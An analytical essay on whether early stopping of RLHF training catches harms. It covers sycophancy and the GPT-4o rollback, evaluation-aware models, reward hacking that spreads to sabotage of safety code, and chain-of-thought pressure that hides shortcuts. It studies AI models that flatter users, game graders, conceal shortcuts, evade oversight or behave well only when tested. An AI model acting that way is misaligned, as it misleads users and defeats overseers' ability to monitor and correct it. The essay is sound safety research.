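Developers can instead train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller model rated as convincing, and trained the smaller model to recognize deceptive ones. People then became faster and more accurate at checking the solutions. The model that wrote the solutions became more accurate than it was at the start, but remained less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer.

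Developers could use debate only to compare checkpoints for early stopping and leave it out of the reward. This would preserve some of the independence that Turner's argument relies on, an advantage that these experiments don't measure. But people would have to judge debates at many checkpoints, and the AI debaters might overlook the same errors as the model they were criticizing.

### How strong the critics' premise is

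There is strong evidence that hurried or poorly informed people approve many wrong answers and can fail to distinguish a harmful model from a useful one. Rising approval alone is therefore a poor reason to keep training.

The evidence that RLHF itself makes errors harder for people to catch is weaker. The largest measured effect comes from reading experiments with serious flaws. The programming result is harder to dismiss, but it involved one small model, ten evaluators and a reward based on two tests. The corrected reading experiment found the opposite result for accuracy, but no one judged whether its remaining errors had become more persuasive.

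The premise is most credible when neither the training evaluator nor the person choosing the checkpoint can verify the model's claims. When both can see the relevant evidence and have time to use it, these studies give little reason to assume that training will usually mislead them. Researchers could test this directly by having people judge successive checkpoints from a well-built RLHF run on questions with known answers, under different time limits.

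## Would early stopping have caught sycophancy?

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, is a hard case for early stopping. People often like sycophantic answers, so their ratings may not fall as the problem grows. Most models are already sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins, and training can increase the sycophancy from the first update, with no turning point to watch for. Sycophancy also caused the best-documented product failure of this kind, when OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

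### Why raters reward it

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. For example, when a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized for a mistake they hadn't made. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions after this challenge, and GPT-4 on 42%.

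To see whether human preferences encouraged this behavior, the team analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also favored truthful answers.

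The team then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared truthful answers with very persuasive sycophantic ones, each the best of 4,096 drafts according to a reward model. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates how strongly the model favors false answers, because the brief corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

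Crowd workers without internet access also compared the sycophantic answers with the corrections that included explanations. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers were judging answers to someone else's message, and a user who holds the false belief may find agreement even more appealing.

### More optimization can raise or lower it

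Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy as they optimized answers against Claude 2's reward model:

- *feedback sycophancy*, or praising a piece of work more when the user likes it
- *answer sycophancy*, or shifting an answer toward the user's guess
- *mimicry sycophancy*, or repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem

Choosing the best of up to 32 responses reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. More optimization therefore did not always mean more sycophancy, even of the same type.

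Even when optimization reduced sycophancy, much of it remained. In another test, the team instructed a model to be sycophantic and chose the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers that Claude 2's reward model selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what determines whether optimization increases or decreases sycophancy. In their model of RLHF, optimization of strength β multiplies the weight of an answer with reward r by e^(βr). Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief in a prompt 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Optimization then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the rate of agreement rises to 22% at β = 0.1, 40% at β =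 1 and 65% at β = 2. Every increase in β, starting from zero, raises the rate further. If corrections scored one point more instead, every increase in β would lower it.

Real answers vary in their scores, but Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for weak optimization. It increases sycophancy if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimization can turn a decrease in sycophancy into an increase, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores may come to dominate. Agreement is often common in the starting model, so it can grow a great deal with little KL divergence, and a limit on divergence may not prevent it either.

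The team also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A stopping rule based on average sycophancy could miss this, since the average can improve while the model gets worse on a third of the questions.

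### How much is there before preference training

Early stopping can at best return a model to the start of the stage that developers are monitoring. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at that point in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had published checkpoints from each stage of training. Models that had learned from sample answers but not yet from preferences already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

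OLMo 3 was the only model whose scores rose on all three tests during preference training:

| Test of OLMo 3 | Starting model | After sample answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Echoes the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging people who seek advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

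After the sample-answer stage, OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose most during the final stage, by 11.7 points. That stage rewards answers that a program can verify, so raters' approval can't directly explain the rise. Developers watching only the verified scores would have had little reason to suspect the increase.

These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Other AI models wrote many of the sample answers, and preference training may have already made those models sycophantic.

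*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. The researchers asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The share of answers it abandoned rose from 12% before preference training to 32% afterward. Yang's team had used four increasingly forceful rebuttals on open-ended questions, which already produced a high score before preference training and may have left less room for an increase.

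Nothing in the preference data looked sycophantic. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The problem seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the researchers swapped the labels in that half and trained OLMo 3 on it, the model abandoned only 0.6% of its answers. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples from the full dataset of about 260,000 made little difference.

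Blank and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of this data. With more data, sycophancy increased in much the same way as the models' ability to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, and it reached its full level after about 75,000 pairs. Stopping early enough to avoid most of the sycophancy would therefore probably mean giving up much of what the models were supposed to learn from the data. But the researchers compared separate training runs rather than checkpoints from a single run.

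Some of the disagreement between studies disappears once researchers distinguish giving weight to a claim in the prompt from giving in when a user objects without a reason. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every starting model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But the starting models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without a reason. Giving in to such objections appeared later, by the end of training on sample answers.

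Preference training then had different effects depending on the recipe. OLMo 2's tendency to give in grew at each stage, so stopping earlier would have limited it. In Tülu 3, preference training reduced this tendency, and stopping earlier would have left the model more sycophantic.

### How users rate it

Developers often test an assistant by asking whether users like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

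People still prefer the sycophantic assistant when they can compare it directly with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

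More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used an ordinary assistant, an objective one or one of two deliberately sycophantic ones. Average satisfaction was highest with the ordinary assistant, at 4.41, compared with 3.76 for the objective one. Choosing a checkpoint by these ratings might have ruled out extreme flattery, but it would also have disfavored a more objective model.

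Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers online discussions of ChatGPT. Some people complained that constant validation made its feedback worthless, while others welcomed the support. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. A small group of users may recognize a fault clearly but barely affect an average rating.

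### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

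Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent raters do, because users who hold a false belief tend to reward answers that agree with it.

Before the release, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability and behavior | Generally good |
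| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, even though the measurements looked good. It released the update, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

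Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, testers had concerns and the company gave more weight to the metrics.

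The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

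OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would add sycophancy tests and treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could now be enough to stop a release even when A/B tests looked good. The company also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early.

### What a release decision reveals about stopping

OpenAI was deciding whether to release a finished model, not when to halt a training run. It has not reported whether earlier checkpoints from the same run were less sycophantic, so nobody outside the company can tell whether stopping sooner would have produced a better model.

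In both decisions, developers still compare versions of a model and keep one based on an evaluator's scores. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the training evaluator and the release evaluator were both partly users reacting to their own conversations. The separate checks Turner argues for offer little protection here, because both evaluators favored flattery. If OpenAI had used the same A/B tests to choose among checkpoints, the more flattering ones would probably have scored higher.

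The rollback also shows the limits of returning to an earlier version. OpenAI went back to a model from late March that staff called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to keep GG's gains over its predecessors in math, science and coding.

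### Two readings of the same failure

Critics can point out that OpenAI's measurements generally favored a worse model. User approval, the deciding signal, seems to have risen because the model had become more sycophantic. People who knew the product well had warned OpenAI, but the company gave more weight to the measurements. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the company's biggest mistake.

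Optimists can answer that people did detect the fault. Some testers sensed it before the release, and the public recognized it within hours or days. OpenAI had not included a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. On this reading, the failure came from a fixable gap in the release process, and the company quickly undid the damage.

The speed of the rollback is only limited evidence for early stopping, because developers are supposed to catch a decline before users encounter it, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whereas the A/B tests averaged everyone's reactions. The results may have differed because people in an A/B test see only their own conversations. Someone who is told that their idea is brilliant may not suspect a problem until they learn that ChatGPT also praises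 bad ideas, such as the soggy cereal café.

The rollback did not end the problem. GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a distinctly less validating model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises sycophancy caused, but HH was available for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have prevented most of the harm from flattery that lasted longer.

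Events after August also cast doubt on the optimists' premise that developers have good reason to act. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company has a strong reason to reverse course after an obvious embarrassment like HH, but a reason to wait when a milder fault keeps people coming back.

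### How undetectable was it?

The answer depends on the evaluator. For users in the A/B tests, sycophancy was the hardest kind of damage to detect because it looked like an improvement and raised their scores. The offline evaluations missed it because none of them measured it. The expert testers detected it, but they had only an impression to weigh against favorable numbers.

Early stopping based on user approval would therefore probably not have caught the sycophancy. A sycophancy test, or a rule that let testers block a release, would have had a good chance of catching the jump from GG to HH. Neither would necessarily have led OpenAI to reject GG, because someone would first have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much.

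The test would also have to measure the right behavior. Yang and colleagues found that after Tülu 3 was trained on sample answers, it abandoned correct answers less often (50.9% of the time, down from 59.0%), but its score for flattering people who sought advice, or avoiding challenging them, rose from 47.5% to 74.5%. Preference training then made it even less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to echo opinions. A developer could therefore approve or reject the same checkpoint depending on which test they ran.

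Counting changed answers can also mislead because a model's confidence affects the count. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models much more confident in their answers, so a user's suggestion changed fewer of them even when it carried as much weight as before. The trained models adopted the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it appeared in the same message as the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user made it after the model had answered. And because HH's most visible faults were flattery and validation, it might also have passed a test that only checked whether it kept its correct answers.

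## What if the model behaves well only when it is evaluated?

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia asks Doomimir to set aside AI systems that fake good behavior. Such a system would defeat early stopping more completely than flattery or persuasive errors do, because expert evaluators with plenty of time could still find nothing wrong. Current models often recognize when they are being tested, and some take shortcuts without mentioning them, but it is much less clear whether any behave well only because someone is checking.

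### Misleading answers and changed behavior

When an assistant invents a quotation, the quotation appears in the answer that evaluators score, so a reader with the source could find the error. As with deceptive inflation, the assistant doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose a coding agent leaves failing tests alone when a task looks like a benchmark, but deletes them in a customer's project. The work its evaluators see is good, so giving them more time or better tools to inspect it would only confirm that.

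The agent may have learned this difference without any plan, for example if training penalized deleting tests only on tasks that looked like benchmarks. *Deliberate deception* is the narrower case in which a model works out that it is being tested and behaves well in order to pass. A stopping rule receives the same good scores in both cases.

### Why every checkpoint can pass

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If it misbehaves at a rate b in ordinary use and recognizes a share a of tests, evaluators measure a rate of (1 − a)b. Both numbers can grow during training:

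| Checkpoint | Misbehavior in ordinary use | Share of tests recognized | Misbehavior measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Middle | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Late | 20% | 98% | 0.4% |

Misbehavior in use grows tenfold while the rate measured in evaluations falls by four-fifths. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate would choose the worst one. Retesting the saved checkpoints would give the same ranking, unless the new tests were harder for the model to recognize as tests.

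Evaluations can still detect a rise in bad behavior when the model recognizes some of the tests. If it recognized half of them throughout training, the measured rate would be half the real rate, but both would rise tenfold. The measured rate falls only when the unrecognized share, 1 − a, shrinks by a larger factor than the real rate, b, grows.

Even if a model recognizes tests at a steady rate, this can delay a stop when developers weigh misbehavior against the benefits of further training. The tests it recognizes show the benefits but not the damage, so *a* plays the same role as the missed share *s* in the earlier toy model, where missing half the damage wiped out the entire gain from training.

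### Halting before the model can hide anything

A model that behaves well only during evaluation must be able to tell tests from ordinary use and have some tendency or motive to act differently outside tests. If developers stop training before the model has both, its test results are still informative. Early stopping could therefore help even if no score ever falls.

It is hard to know when to halt training. Developers can test directly whether a model is able to behave well only when it is evaluated. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's most capable models, includes such a test. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a level of "stealth and situational awareness" at which a model might evade human oversight without extra safeguards. A developer could halt training whenever a model approached that level, even if its behavior looked good.

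Stopping training before a model can recognize tests would limit its usefulness, because both depend on some of the same abilities. It might also come too late. If the model can already recognize tests when the monitored stage of training begins, every checkpoint from that stage has the ability, and developers have to rely on the model having no motive to behave differently during tests. That motive is harder to test for than the ability, because a model that can hide it might do so.

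### How often models recognize tests

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker recalls a model whose outputs mentioned, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, that it might be in a test. OpenAI's o3 later showed significantly stronger signs of this. Some training intended to make models behave better also at least doubled their awareness of being in an evaluation.

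If a model behaves well only when it is evaluated, its test scores could improve because it recognizes more tests, even if its behavior in use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test, and never when it does. If training raises recognition from 20% of tests to 40%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 8% to 6%, although the model behaves no better in use.

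The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, reports that evaluation awareness was much higher in Argon, with mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. Researchers usually measure awareness by what a model writes in its reasoning, which may miss some of it. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. The company recommends tracking it especially during training, because models may later stop writing it out legibly. If such remarks become rarer, the model may be thinking about oversight less or only mentioning it less.

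Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model may do things in a supposed simulation that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real, and tests would then exaggerate its misbehavior.

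One of the four cases, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the case because it left out some that turned out to involve internet access. The company found the case in August, months after releasing Opus 4.6. Evidence about an early version can therefore come too late for a release decision even when the model has hidden nothing.

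### Cheating as a warning

Visible cheating may give developers a warning before they face anything subtler. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew such cheats would earn reward.

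At about the time the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehavior rose sharply in tests. It began to cooperate with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code for safety research, although training had rewarded neither.

The cheating gave little advance warning of the wider problem, but a signal that rises along with the damage is enough for early stopping. Halting training once cheating became common, and going back to a checkpoint from before then, would probably have avoided most of the wider problem. Unlike the researchers, though, developers may not know which cheats to look for.

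Later training also made the damage harder to see. After the team trained the model to behave well using ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who chose a checkpoint by chat tests alone would have concluded that the problem was gone.

A study from August 2026 found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, in the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but on requests unrelated to grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, it was no worse than ordinary Claude Opus. However, the researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

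Hacker Opus behaved worse when it could see a grader, the opposite of what critics usually fear. Tests that avoided any sign of grading would have missed the damage. Developers therefore need to compare a model's behavior with and without signs of grading, not just make tests look like ordinary use.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training accident

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Such a model can lower its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

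The accident is associated with Argon because Google reported it alongside that model, but it did not happen in Argon's own training. A passage from the safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over that run, Google found three changes:

- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%.
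- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in discussion of hacking.

A rough calculation shows what different stopping rules would have made of this. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a sample of its work at the start, and that the number of shortcuts grew as much as the associated features did:

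| Shortcuts in the sample | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |
| Total | 100 | 126 | +26% |

A developer who tracked only hacking-related terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. This measure would not have triggered a stop, and a rule that kept the checkpoint with the fewest such terms would have favored a late one. The number of shortcuts that the model admitted to fell by only about 10%, but that would also have wrongly suggested improvement. The model evidently still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, but used fewer hacking-related terms.

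Only the solutions revealed the increase. Google could have used them to decide when to stop the run, because the shortcuts left traces in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. The accident therefore shows that the reasoning failed as a signal while the solutions remained usable. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since penalizing certain words can make them rarer without any intent to deceive.

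Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have had similar lapses. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report also covers reasoning exposed to grading pressure.

Removing the penalty may not be enough to keep shortcuts visible. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for giving those answers. After reinforcement learning alone, 88% of responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 6% when the team had first trained the model to acknowledge such hints. A stopping rule based on admitted shortcuts may therefore depend on how developers trained the model before the run began.

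### Why deliberate deception may be rare

Optimists have reasons to doubt that training would produce a deliberately deceptive model. Training changes a model in small steps, each of which strengthens whatever earned more reward on the latest examples. A scheme to pass tests and misbehave later requires an aim that the model would pursue outside tests, an ability to recognize tests, and reasoning that connects the two. A half-formed scheme earns no more reward than honest good behavior, so training should not build one up piece by piece. A model that acquires a bad aim before it can hide it will also tend to act on that aim openly, which gives developers a chance to correct it.

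This argument is strongest when training rewards good behavior accurately. When training rewards cheating, some parts of the scheme earn reward on their own. For example, a model can earn reward immediately by working out what a grader checks, before it has any larger aim. And if a deceptive model and an honest one earn equal reward, training doesn't push the model toward or away from deception.

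Some test results are encouraging. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in scenarios built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. But the reasons for good behavior also matter. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which Argon rejected a "compiler hijack" because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason might carry less weight if the model expected nobody to be watching.

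A deceptive model that reasons in writing would also have to keep its plan out of that reasoning, but most models are bad at controlling what they write there. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers reduced this control more than tenfold, so further training may sometimes make concealment harder.

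Some models are exceptions. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any other current model, and nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks, which offers some protection there and less on easy tasks.

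Developers have also acted on deception they could see. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. According to News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and not always honest with users about what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the week before, OpenAI had announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

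This is much better evidence for the optimists than the GPT-4o rollback, because OpenAI stopped before the public had used the model and gave up a more capable product to do so. But the deception showed up in tests, and a model that reported its actions honestly only when it recognized a test could have passed them.

### What a clean test result is worth

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior. The report says the argument could be wrong if models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, if their abilities change suddenly with scale, or if they recognize evaluations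 more often than the company thinks.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

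The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This partly reflects their limited access, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Still, reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. It resembles the argument for stopping training before a model can deceive, and it does not guarantee that anyone will notice when a model gains that ability.

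The value of a passing result depends on how likely the test is to catch a misaligned model. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a checkpoint is seriously misaligned. If their tests would catch 90% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If the tests would catch only 20%, because misaligned models usually recognize them and behave well, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.

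Repeating the tests helps if their failures are independent. Ten independent tests that each catch 20% of misaligned models would together catch about 89%. But a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it, and testing ten successive checkpoints may repeat the same failure ten times.

Anthropic examines partly trained models. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company checked for deliberate underperformance in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, including some from two partly trained snapshots. It reasoned that a model might not always write down an intention to underperform, but would probably do so sometimes. This is a reasonable assumption for models that reveal a lot in their reasoning, but the Google accident shows how training can weaken it.

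In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic warned that increasingly capable models had become better at circumventing oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives or behavior. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic also said in the filing that it had found no evidence that the models in the four cybersecurity incidents had tried to evade oversight.

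Current evidence doesn't show how often a model that passes its tests would behave differently if it were certain nobody was checking. Researchers can plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether their tests find it at successive checkpoints, which would measure how well a stopping rule handles faults of that kind. But a fault that arises naturally might be easier or harder to find, and if every test missed it, researchers wouldn't know to compare it with the planted ones.

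## Does a training limit fixed in advance protect without detection?

A limit that developers set before training, whether on steps, KL divergence or n, offers some protection even against a model that fools every evaluator, because it restricts how much more common a behavior can become. It protects well against behavior that was very rare at the start and poorly against behavior that was already common, such as flattery.

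### How much best-of-n can amplify a behavior

Suppose an assistant cites a made-up court ruling in a fraction p of its answers before any optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the chosen answer can contain a made-up ruling only if at least one of the n drafts does. This has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 64, at most 0.64% of the chosen answers contain a made-up ruling. This bound holds even if the proxy scores made-up rulings above everything else and nobody knows the problem exists.

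The same limit applies to each individual answer, which best-of-n can make at most n times as likely as it was. Let F be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the probability that it scores lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n chooses that answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, provided no two answers have the same score. This equals the answer's original probability, F − F⁻, times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so the sum is at most n.

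Jessica Taylor proved a matching result for a *quantilizer*, a system that ranks possible actions by a proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. The possible actions come from a base distribution, such as what a person might do in the same situation. Quantilizing drops the actions outside the top fraction and makes the others 1/q times as likely. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the examples of picking from the top 10%, where expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from the top 1%, where it is at most 100 times. No other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the proxy.

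These guarantees cover one choice at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each of six steps, a harmful sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely. Developers can limit the increase to a factor of 10 by ranking whole sequences instead of single actions, but the agent then optimizes much less.

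### A KL limit allows much more

Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how much more common an answer can become, like the n in best-of-n sampling, so developers usually limit the model's KL divergence from the original model. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay moderate while a few kinds of answer become thousands of times as common.

Suppose training raises the rate of some behavior from p to q. Whatever else changes, the KL divergence is at least

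q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Under a limit of K nats, the highest possible rate is the q at which this expression equals K, or 100% if the expression never gets that high. A simpler, slightly looser bound follows from the fact that q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) is never below −log 2:

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

If a behavior's starting probability p is ten times smaller, the best-of-n bound is also ten times smaller. The KL bound shrinks far less, because it depends only on the logarithm of p. The table compares best-of-64 with the worst that any method could do within the same 3.17 nats.

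| Rate before optimization | Highest rate with best-of-64 | Highest rate within 3.17 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 80% |
| 1 in 5 | Over 99.99% | 100% |

A behavior that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 42% becomes 4,200 times as common. That contributes 0.42 × log 4,200, or about 3.5 nats, and the other answers, which become less likely, reduce the total by about 0.3.

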